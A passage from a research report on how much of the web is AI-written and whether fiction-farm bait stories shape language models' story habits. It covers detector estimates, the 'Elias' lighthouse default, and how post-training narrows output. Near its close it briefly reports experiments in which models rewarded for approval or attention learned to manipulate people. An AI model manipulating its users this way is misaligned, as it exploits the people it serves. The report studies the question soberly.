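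The estimates are weakest after 2021, because no recent crawl is free of AI text and so nobody can measure false flags on today's web in the same way. If detectors now make more mistakes on human pages than they used to, those mistakes account for some of the apparent growth in AI text. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change once, after the old crawls ended. In the versions of their model that did this and also let AI text grow over time, the August 2026 figure was between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small pilot that let the rate of false flags drift from crawl to crawl, the latest figures ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the team allowed. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

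The estimates for other languages are even weaker. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in the tests, which included no Dutch. The detectors are least reliable on non-English websites, including those the Vietnamese networks run for Belgian and Dutch readers.

The 24% includes text that people wrote and a model only edited. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of texts that people had written with a language model, so a story that a person wrote and a model polished would often count. The 24% is also a corrected average over millions of pages, so it can't be used to determine who wrote any one story. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described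 the case.

### New pages and all pages

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same archive and the same Open Pangram detector but reported a much lower figure. Of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Pew did not correct for detector errors, and it counted pages differently. Visokay and colleagues calculated that their detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of pages if they had included all English pages and had not extracted the main text first. They wrote that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%.

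Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's .com pages from January 2021, but 5.2% of the English .com pages in Visokay and colleagues' old crawls. Pew probably used a stricter setting or prepared the text differently, which may explain the rest of the gap. A stricter setting produces fewer false flags but also misses more AI text, so Pew's 10% is probably too low.

Pew also found that more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship, which explains most of the disagreement in the headlines. A crawl also includes many pages older than ChatGPT, so its overall AI share is roughly the share of pages that are recent multiplied by the AI share among those recent pages. If nearly all the flagged pages were recent, Pew's two figures imply that recent pages made up a little under 30% of its sample.

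*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, counted only new material. Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, ran each through three commercial detectors, and averaged the results. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in early 2025. It has stayed near half since, with 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

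Graphite tested its detectors, and each flagged less than 2% of the 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. On average, each also missed less than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But no human had edited those generated articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) noted that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI, which makes any count messy.

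Graphite's plateau is compatible with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found. If half of all new pages are AI-written and that fraction never changes, AI text makes up 10% of the web when new pages are 20% of it, and 20% when they are 40%. AI text's share of the web keeps rising towards one half as long as new pages replace old ones.

Graphite suspects that the share levelled off because publishers found that AI articles did poorly in search engines. Poor search performance would do little to deter a fiction farm, which gets its readers from Facebook.

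### Whole sites

Fiction farms work at the level of the website, and *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole sites. The researchers scored 15 pages of English prose from each site with Binoculars and recorded the nine deciles of the scores. They used a simple classifier to predict from those nine numbers whether a language model had written most of the site. They trained and tested it on 10,000 sites from 2014 and on copies of some of those sites in which a language model had replaced the main text.

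Using several pages per site makes the method more accurate, because a detector's mistakes on single pages matter less when most pages give the same result. The classifier missed 15.2% of the AI-written test sites when it used one page per site, and 1.5% when it used 15. With 15 pages, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites.

In a sample of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl going back to 2020, 7.3% were mostly AI-written. The share rose from 2.0% for sites whose earliest sampled page was from late 2022 to 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026.

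The fall probably reflects the detector's limitations more than a change in the web. He and colleagues generated test sites with models released in 2026, and Binoculars missed all of those written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, giving their text scores typical of human writing. The commercial version of Pangram caught every page in a smaller test, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, while Binoculars would cost about $300. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower limits.

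The same weakness may explain why, in Visokay and colleagues' data, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, although it had caught 34% to 73% of AI text in the benchmarks. If website operators now use recent models, Binoculars would miss most of their text. Another possibility is that many of Open Pangram's flags are mistakes, in which case the true share would be below 24%.

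| Source | What was counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026, corrected for errors | 24% (33% of English-only pages) |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026, uncorrected | 10% (over a third of pages newer than ChatGPT) |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and colleagues | Sites with English prose whose earliest sampled page dates from early 2026 | At least 21% |

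DeGenTWeb covered informational prose, such as news and how-to guides, and did not report on story sites. But it did find businesses that resemble fiction farms. The largest group with a single owner had 18 sites about recipes, homes and lifestyle, all using the same Google advertising account. Each site credited its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites held more than 290,000 posts.

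Some operators also reuse old web addresses. The researchers collected a second sample from Bing search results and found 1,669 AI-written sites with archived pages from before 2023. About a third of these addresses had been unused or inactive before ChatGPT's release. HackySackGame.com, for example, once showed a placeholder page and now carries advice about injuries. A fiction farm that bought an old address would also get any links still pointing to it, so Common Crawl might collect more pages from it than from a new domain.

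### Narrative text in an older corpus

The share of stories in a corpus has to be measured separately from the share of AI text. Johnson and colleagues examined narrative in NarraDolma, a set of about 13 million labelled three-sentence passages from about 3.7 million documents in the Dolma corpus.

They measured 12 features. Five concern the characters: how far the passage follows one person's point of view, how central that person's emotions and thoughts are, whether their situation changes, and how much conflict there is. Four concern the setting: how concrete the language is, how firmly the passage is placed in time and in space, and how much sensory detail it has. The other three concern events: how many there are, how often neighbouring events follow in a clear order, and how often they cause one another.

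The team could not label 13 million passages by hand, so it trained two small classifiers to label most of them. First, one author annotated 400 passages, and other annotators independently labelled some of the same ones. Their agreement averaged 0.75 for the character features and 0.69 for the setting, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team then compared three language models with the human labels and chose Google's Gemma 4 to label 25,000 training passages for each classifier. On 200 held-out passages, agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for conflict and 0.71 for emotion, but only 0.62 for change in a character's situation. Labels of this quality are good enough for comparing large groups of documents but unreliable for any single document.

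Most documents scored close to the minimum on all five character features, even though Johnson and colleagues had selected for narrative, so only a minority of this corpus takes readers inside a character's experience. Conflict was high in Reddit posts, old books from Project Gutenberg, and pages about crime and law. Point of view was strongest in Reddit posts, Gutenberg books, pages about literature and social life, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. The crime pages scored low on point of view, presumably because they report conflicts from the outside.

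Point of view, inner emotion and thought had an average correlation of 0.75, so emotional passages are probably concentrated in much the same places as point of view.

The story of the old woman at her son's wedding would score high on point of view, emotion and conflict, and low on time and place. Johnson and colleagues say a similar profile, with strong characters and events but little setting, is common in first-person web narratives. An honest post about a family quarrel would also fit this profile. A farm story differs in its withheld secret and public reversal, but these are usually too far apart in the text for three sentences to include both.

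The label "creative writing" is also broad. Johnson and colleagues compared the spread of scores within each category with the spread across the whole sample. The ratio was 0.31 for technical documentation, so those pages are much alike. It was 1.01 for creative writing, so those pages differ from each other about as much as pages in the sample generally do. A developer who adds more creative writing to a corpus could be adding literary novels, fan fiction or bait.

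NarraDolma can't supply a percentage for the estimate. Three quarters of its passages come from text that a classifier had already labeled as narrative, so its proportions don't apply to Dolma as a whole. Dolma is also old. The paper describing it was published in 2024, and Visokay and colleagues found that even in February and March of that year, AI text had reached only 7.0% of .com pages. Any farm fiction in Dolma was therefore mostly written by people. NarraDolma shows where such stories would be found, but it contains little of what operators have generated since.

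### A rough estimate for AI-written literature

A more recent corpus provides a starting point. Hamilton and Mimno examined the training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of its 3.89 billion pretraining documents, about 33 million carried the label "Literature", or 0.85%. If a corpus had the same share of literature, came entirely from the August 2026 crawl, and had as much AI text in its literature as on the average web page, then

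0.85% × 23.6% ≈ 0.20%

of its documents would be AI-written or AI-edited literature. In a corpus the size of OLMo 3's, that would be nearly 8 million documents. The figure doesn't describe OLMo 3 itself, whose pretraining data Hamilton and Mimno call predominantly human-written.

The AI share is the easier of the two factors to vary. If AI-written literature were mainly on long English .com pages with few incoming links, the earlier figure of roughly 47% would apply, and AI-written literature's share of the corpus would double to 0.4%. But a developer is more likely to combine crawls from many years, which dilutes recent text. Working backwards from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues reported gives an AI share of about 6% for a corpus with equal amounts of text from every year since 2019. AI-written literature would then make up 0.05% of that corpus.

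Other influences are harder to put a number on. Several could make the true share higher:

- Stories are easy to generate, and an operator doesn't need to check any facts, so literature may contain more AI text than the average page.
- AI text is still growing by about eight percentage points a year, so later crawls will contain more of it.
- Training counts tokens, and AI text is most common on long pages. Its share of the tokens could exceed its share of the documents.

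Others could make it lower:

- Quality filters discard many pages, and some developers also use AI-text detectors as filters.
- Much published literature predates language models, and some web pages reproduce old books.
- Open Pangram's false flags may have become more common since 2021, as in the pilot that gave 9% to 22%.

None of these figures is an estimate of farm fiction, because "AI-written literature" includes other material and misses some farm stories. It includes AI-generated book summaries, study guides and fan fiction that were not written as bait. Hamilton and Mimno trained a separate classifier to find the stories, because the Literature label also covers non-fiction. The category excludes farm stories written by people and any that a topic classifier filed elsewhere. Such misfiling may be common, since a story about a cruel stepmother presented as a true confession could easily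 be labelled "social life". The share of farm fiction might therefore be far below 0.2% or above it.

A small share of all documents can still be a noticeable share of the stories. Suppose a fiction farm owned a network as large as the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites, and a crawler and the filters kept all 290,000 of its pages. They would make up less than 0.01% of a corpus the size of OLMo 3's, but they would equal about 0.9% of its literary documents. The real contribution would be smaller, because Common Crawl takes only a sample of most sites and deduplication removes some of what it takes.

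### How to count it directly

Researchers could replace this estimate with a count, and most of the tools already exist. The quickest approach starts from a list of known sites. Fact-checkers and advertising investigators have identified some of the domains, including the roughly seventy behind the Dutch-language pages. Shared advertising accounts can extend the list, because ads on sites with the same account number pay the same owner. DeGenTWeb reports shared accounts on 17.3% of AI-written sites with readable account or affiliate codes, about twice the rate on other sites.

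Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in each crawl, so a researcher could count a farm's pages without downloading them. Looking up the same addresses in an open corpus would show how many passed its filters. The researcher would also have to check dates, because a reused domain may have held harmless content a few years earlier. The count would be a lower limit, since any list of farms leaves out those that nobody has noticed.

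A second approach searches the text for phrases that farms repeat. Some story sites end each page with a standard notice that real events inspired the tale and names have been changed. Others leave traces of the language model. DeGenTWeb describes a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with a formatting code that models put before web pages they generate. Searching for such phrases takes few resources and also works for farms that are on no list. But text extraction may strip out notices at the foot of a page, and a careful operator leaves no traces of the model. A sincere memoir may carry the same notice, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches.

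A trained classifier could find farm stories that have neither a known address nor a telltale phrase. It could be built like Hamilton and Mimno's fiction classifier. They used a language model to label 200,000 passages as fiction or not, then trained a much faster program on those labels. On a test set that was half fiction, the program found 98% of the fiction but also accepted about a third of the non-fiction, so a quarter of the passages it called fiction were something else. The test passages came from published books, so ordinary web pages may be easier to rule out.

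Errors like these matter far more when the target is rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is farm fiction, and a classifier finds 90% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. In a million documents it would find 900 farm stories and flag nearly 10,000 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.12%, as He and colleagues achieved by judging 15 pages at once, about 43% would be right. Judging whole sites suits farm fiction particularly well, because fifteen stories about humiliated mothers-in-law on the same site, all with the same reversal, are hard to explain any other way, while a single story proves little.

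The formula that corrects an AI-text detector would also work for a farm-fiction classifier if the researcher knew the classifier's error rates, but those would be harder to find. Visokay and colleagues could assume that almost every flag on a page from before 2022 was a mistake, because hardly anyone was publishing AI text then. That assumption doesn't work for farm fiction, which is older than language models and appears in old crawls. People would have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged pages and decide which ones were farm stories. They would need whole pages, because the ending reveals that a story is formulaic.

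## Where models' story habits come from

When a user asks for a story without further instructions, current assistants often write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Researchers have traced this story default through a model's training text more closely than any other. Although it has nothing to do with farm fiction, it is therefore the best available evidence on whether such defaults come from the web or from post-training.

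### The lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno collected stories from four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small version of OLMo that reasons before it answers. They wrote five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and sent each request to each model 1,000 times. Another model then extracted character names, settings and occupations from the 20,000 stories.

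Eleven words stood out, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six were the occupations clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Hamilton and Mimno used small models to keep costs down, but observed that larger models from the same families tell similar stories.

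The words on the list fit an old-fashioned village and include none of the second phones, contested wills and wedding receptions of farm fiction. If the genre strongly influenced what models write by default, some of these details should have appeared. However, the researchers recorded names, places and jobs but not plots, so a model's story about a lighthouse keeper could still have the secret and the moral typical of farm fiction.

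To find out where the words came from, Hamilton and Mimno counted them in several kinds of text. The novels in the table are 2,700 books published between 2007 and 2021. The web fiction and the post-training stories come from OLMo 3's training data. All figures are occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Models' own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
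| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels, and about 600 times as common as in web fiction. Amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum have rates similar to those in the novels. So the models did not pick up these words by copying what people usually write.

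Names like "Elara" may well have come from post-training text, but that text leaves the models' use of "lighthouse" largely unexplained. "Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, and 11 times as common in the models' writing as in the post-training stories. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, yet it is some 300 times as common in the models' writing as in the post-training stories.

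At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data. The share was 3.0% among the worked examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno concluded that a small set of documents can have a disproportionate influence when powerful training methods amplify it.

### Weak points in the trace

The rise from 3.0% to 10.9% describes the text that developers fed into each stage, not the stories that the model wrote after it. By number, most of the lighthouse-type stories are in the worked examples, which contain 2,092 of them, compared with 548 in the preference data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data.

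The 10.9% also seems to depend on a single source. Hamilton and Mimno's breakdown lists 1,650 stories from a set of prompts with multiple constraints and 1,751 from a general mix. One of the words appears in 20.4% of the first group and 1.9% of the second. Together, the two groups have almost exactly as many stories as the reinforcement learning data. If they are the same stories, one set of prompts produced nearly the whole increase. Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to copy stored text anyway, because the model writes its own answers.

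The preference data raise a different problem, because Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, explains that the accepted answers for the reasoning version came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from a far smaller Qwen model. If the name Elias is just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs do little to encourage the model to use it.

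A fair comparison would also have to match the requests. Three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and many are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or American cartoons. When a user asks for a scene with a particular cartoon character, the model doesn't need to invent a character such as Elias. The 20,000 test stories answered requests that specified nothing. Suppose only 5% of the post-training stories, or about 3,950, answered such open requests, and that these included 2,000 of the lighthouse-type stories. About half of the relevant examples would then contain one of the words, and a model that imitated them would use the words about as often. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse-type stories were concentrated in generic fiction without dominating any topic, but they did not sort them by how open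 the request was.

Outsiders cannot check any of this for three of the four models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish their training text. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably used similar preference data. The models could also have learned the habit from one another. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to the chat prompts used to train OLMo 3's reasoning version, QwQ-32B wrote the answers to prompts that test precise instruction following, and Qwen 3 32B scored open-ended answers during reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek R1 already tended to write about Elias, OLMo could have picked up the habit from it, and the habit would then come from a model whose training data are closed.

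In the lighthouse study, Hamilton and Mimno located documents that contain the words, but they did not train a model without those documents to see whether the habit disappeared. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

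Their explanation for the habit, that post-training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, is also a conjecture. It could explain why models default to harmless stories, but not why so many of those stories have a lighthouse.

OLMo 3's base model is public, so researchers could prompt it to begin stories and count how often it writes about Elias. If he were already a leading choice, post-training would only have amplified him, but if he almost never appeared, post-training would have introduced him.

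Mozo Quesada and colleagues provide evidence that the habit is not tied to particular names. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name *i* belongs to *cᵢ* of *N* characters, this chance is

Σ *cᵢ*(*cᵢ* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1).

The chance of a match averaged 7.3% when the models chose names freely. Giving the models a list of banned names led them to overuse other names instead, and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries. The researchers had more success when they asked a model for several sets of names, with a probability for each, and then favoured sets whose names it had not overused. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%. So the models can produce plenty of names but keep choosing the same few. A developer who deleted every Elias from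 the post-training data might end up with a model that overuses another name, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not test this because they changed only the prompts.

### Which stage narrows the stories

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3, all from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many distinct answers the 16 amounted to. For creative writing, the base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 distinct ones. After full post-training, the number was about 2.6, both for the version that reasons before answering and for the one that answers directly.

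Across 15 kinds of task, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it trained on worked examples, and only another 4% in preference tuning. The direct version lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the data, because two models wrote the reasoning version's examples, while the direct version's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built the direct version on top of the reasoning version's first stage.

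Hamilton and Mimno tested a reasoning version of OLMo, so much of its narrowing probably happened while it was imitating other models' answers, before any preference tuning. This fits the idea that OLMo inherited Elias. It also makes preference data less likely to be the main cause for OLMo than Hamilton and Mimno suggest, although the cause may be different for the three closed models.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved nearly all of its variety in creative writing, but an AI judge preferred the resulting stories to the base model's only about half the time. It preferred stories from the two fully post-trained versions more than 97% of the time. The narrowing therefore came with a large gain in quality, at least by that judge's standards, and a developer would not want to undo all of the narrowing.

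A finished model's narrow defaults also depend on the chat format. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short, neutral openings such as "Actually," without the usual markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The models wrote about a wide range of subjects, which varied by model family. Llama models produced literary text 9.1% of the time, while OpenAI's open models mostly wrote about programming and mathematics. With the markers, the models often just asked what the user wanted. Much of what a model learned in pretraining therefore remains available, even when ordinary chats rarely bring it out.

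### Less conflict and surprise

Li and colleagues measured the emotional content of stories, which matters more for farm fiction than names and settings do. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length and had four versions of OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model continue it. The versions were the base model and the model from each of the three post-training stages. Each wrote five continuations, which the researchers compared with the author's own.

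Li and colleagues also measured how evenly a story moves between topics. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The ratio is higher when a writer lingers on one subject and then jumps to another than when the writer moves on in equal steps. For *The New Yorker*, it was 0.105 for the human endings, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after training on worked examples and 0.081 after preference tuning, and it did not change after reinforcement learning. The finished model's average step was slightly longer than the human one, but its steps varied less in length.

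The changes in emotion were much larger. A classifier assigned one emotion to each sentence, with these approximate results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training also made the model's endings depend less on the kind of story it was continuing. The combined share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least emotional collections in the human endings, but by only 3.3 points in the finished model's. The share fell most for *The New Yorker*, from 41% in the human endings to about 20% in the model's, and by six or seven points for each of the other two collections. Differences in style between the collections also almost disappeared in the model's endings.

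Post-training therefore seems to move a model's stories away from farm fiction. If farm pages helped fill the base model's stories with quarrels, the finished model's ordinary stories no longer show that effect. Assistant fiction that readers find bland is nearly the opposite of what fiction farms try to produce.

This applies less well to gentler farm stories, such as one about a waitress who pays for an old man's breakfast. The main emotions in such a story are sadness and warmth, which Li and colleagues found stayed comparatively stable after the first stage of post-training. Post-training could therefore subdue the revenge plots and leave the invented kindness largely unchanged.

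The strength of the muting also varies between models. Li and colleagues compared base and finished models from three other families, again on *New Yorker* stories. The combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen, from 68.4% to 35.3% for Llama and from 55.1% to 32.8% for Gemma. The human figure was 41%, so Qwen ended up close to human authors and the other two only moderately below them. OLMo's fall to half the human level may result from its training recipe.

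Li and colleagues suspect that emotional web genres in the training data explain the base model's excess of conflict, but they did not look for those genres in the data. The genres would include farm fiction, but also romance, fan fiction and crime. Some of the excess may instead come from continuations that drifted into another kind of text, since base models tend to wander and this one's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. The researchers also switched to a chat format when they moved from the base model to the first post-trained version, so that comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the format.

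Most importantly for farm fiction, none of the stories the models continued was engagement bait. Given the old woman at her son's wedding, a finished model might deliver the public humiliation the opening sets up, or it might have her quietly forgive everyone. To find out using Li and colleagues' method, a researcher would only need to add a fourth collection, of farm stories cut off before the reversal.

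### Tidy plots and stated morals

A story with muted emotion can still have a formulaic plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared the plots of AI and human stories. The team, from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, took 10,272 short stories from published books and used a model to infer a writing prompt that could have led to each one. They then had each of five models write a story from every prompt, which produced 51,336 AI stories after 24 refusals. They used Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, to answer 304 questions about each story, such as whether it has subplots and who brings about the ending. When people checked 240 of the answers, their agreement with the model was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

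A classifier that used only the answers about narrative, not style, scored 93.2% at telling human stories from AI ones. The table lists some of the differences. Its last column is an interpretation of the farm plots described at the start of this report, not a measurement.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories | Farm formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% | Yes, in a closing moral |
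| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% | Yes |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% | No, the narrator is blameless |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% | Usually, by revealing a secret |
| The ending is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% | Rarely, since the offender is shamed in public |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% | Often, to prompt a comment or share |

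AI stories resemble farm fiction in the first four rows and differ from it in the last two. They also make less use of time jumps and other devices that delay a revelation, which farm stories depend on. Claude's stories escalated less than those from any other source, including human writers. GPT's stories used gossip and rumour to drive the plot in 64% of cases, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources, which makes them closer to tales of family secrets.

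Despite the similarities, models may have learned their plots from sources other than fiction farms. Fables, children's stories and sermons also have simple plots and stated morals, and their presence in a training corpus is far easier to explain. The people or models that judge answers during post-training may also reward stories with a clear point. Russell and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results cannot show which stage of training produced the preference.

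Their human stories also set a high standard, since they include works by Joyce Carol Oates, Stephen King and Harlan Ellison, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. Amateur writers may also explain their themes and leave out subplots. If they do, some of the gap between the human and AI stories is a gap between good and ordinary writing. Comparing the models' stories with ordinary web stories, and with farm stories in particular, would show which they resemble most.

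### How tuning enlarges a small lean

Hamilton and Mimno's results raise the question of how a rare habit could become so common. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one mechanism, typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so when they compare two equally good answers, they should lean towards the more conventional one. Preference tuning should then teach the model to do the same.

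The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful when a base model assigned its text a higher probability. This held for both base models they used.

The effect on training follows from the reweighting formula introduced earlier, in which a finished model gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*), where *p* is the base model's probability. Suppose that the reward *r* has two parts,

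*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* log *p*(*y*),

where *u* is the answer's real usefulness and *α* is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this into the formula gives

*p*(*y*)^*γ* × exp(*u*(*y*) / *β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

If *α* is above zero, then *γ* is above one, and training raises the base model's probabilities to the power *γ*. When two answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, so only this power changes their relative probabilities. For example, if *α* is twice *β*, then *γ* is 3. If the base model produces one ending twice as often as another that is equally useful, the finished model will produce it 2³ = 8 times as often. A 67/33 split becomes 89/11, even though nobody thought the favoured ending was better.

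The effect is stronger when there are many alternatives. Suppose a base model uses one name in 10% of its stories and 90 other names in 1% each. With the same *γ* of 3, the leading name ends up in about 92% of stories.

Real differences in quality can offset this. In the example with two endings, raters would have to value the rarer ending about 1.4*β* more than the common one to bring the ratio back from 8:1 to 2:1. In fiction, many different stories are about equally good, so there may often be no such difference to offset the effect.

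The power of 3 is an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. However, they used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Their estimates therefore support a positive *α* but cannot be used directly in the formula to find *γ* for a story.

Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain Elias. It favours what is already probable under the base model, and Elias is a rare name in web fiction, so the bias alone should have produced common names. It could still have contributed if the worked examples had first made Elias one of the likeliest names. OLMo's data are compatible with that sequence, since Elias is 13 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, and far more common still in the models' output.

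Through this mechanism, post-training could make farm stories rarer in response to open requests but more common in response to requests close to the genre's usual plots. Suppose the base model, asked only to "write a story", would write a farm story 1% of the time and the most common kind of story 10% of the time. Cubing these probabilities turns a ratio of 1 to 10 into 1 to 1,000, so farm stories practically disappear. But farm stories may make up much of the base model's training data on some subjects, such as a mother whose son's bride insults her at the wedding. If the base model, asked for a story on that subject, favours the public reversal over a quieter ending by 2 to 1, the finished model will favour it by 8 to 1.

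Reinforcement learning can make a slightly more common type of output increasingly common, even without bias among raters. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which every correct answer earns the same reward. The model learns from the answers it happens to produce, so a type of solution that starts out slightly more common gets reinforced more often and becomes more common still. As the alternatives become rare, the model receives almost no training signal that could bring them back. The analysis concerns problems with checkable answers. If the same thing happens with stories, a habit could become dominant partly through luck early in training.

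*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training on worked examples can leave a model's output either less varied or more varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Preference tuning reduces variety more consistently. A developer who wants more varied stories may therefore be able to get them by choosing better examples.

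Much of the variety also remains in the finished model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers, each with a probability, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A model can probably still write the plots it rarely produces by default, including farm plots.

### Elias Thorne on the web

The lighthouse keeper now has the surname Thorne and has spread beyond chatbots. Daniel May, a software engineer, asked eight models from different companies for a ten-sentence story, and four wrote about a lighthouse keeper. May reports in *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author* that Google searches for "Elias Thorne" were flat from 2015 until late 2025 and peaked in early 2026.

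By then the name Elias Thorne was also appearing on books. On Amazon, May found it on a psychological thriller, a book on Greek mythology, a guide to YouTube's algorithm and a handbook of alternative cancer treatments. The handbook ranked only about 2.7 millionth among all books, but 18th in the small category of oncology nursing, where patients and carers might come across it. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that Thorne stories are also flooding YouTube and fake news sites. Gizmodo adds that ambient music tracks list him as the artist.

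In this case, the habit almost certainly spread from the models to the web. The 11 words were rare in the web text OLMo 3 was trained on, and hardly anyone searched for Elias Thorne until after assistants had started writing about lighthouse keepers. Search figures measure public interest rather than the number of pages, so they give only a rough date. But no one has found an earlier wave of Elias Thorne stories that the models could have learned from.

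The next models will learn from a web that now contains the name Elias Thorne. Someone who finds the name both in a 2026 crawl and in a new model's stories could easily conclude that it originated on the web, when an older model put it there. The new model might also have learned the name from another model's answers in post-training rather than from the web.

The same uncertainty applies to any resemblance between farm fiction and AI stories. If both end with a neat moral, the model may have learned the habit from farm pages, the farm's operator may have published the model's default ending, or both may follow the older tradition of fables. Many operators now generate their stories with the same assistants that researchers test, so some similarity is inevitable.

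Old crawls can help separate these explanations. A plot that was already common on story sites in 2019 cannot have come from ChatGPT, so models may have learned it from the web. A name or phrase that appears only after 2022 more likely spread from models to the web. Common Crawl dates its archives, so researchers could check the revenge plots, the closing morals and the favourite names separately, and may well find that they have different histories.

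## Whether engagement-driven text makes a model manipulative

A model trained on many farm stories might learn to manipulate its users the way the stories manipulate their readers. The experiment that comes closest to testing this used models trained on posts from Twitter (now X) and found alarming personality scores, mainly in one model. Experiments that rewarded models for winning people's approval or attention have produced manipulation more directly.

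### What counts as manipulation

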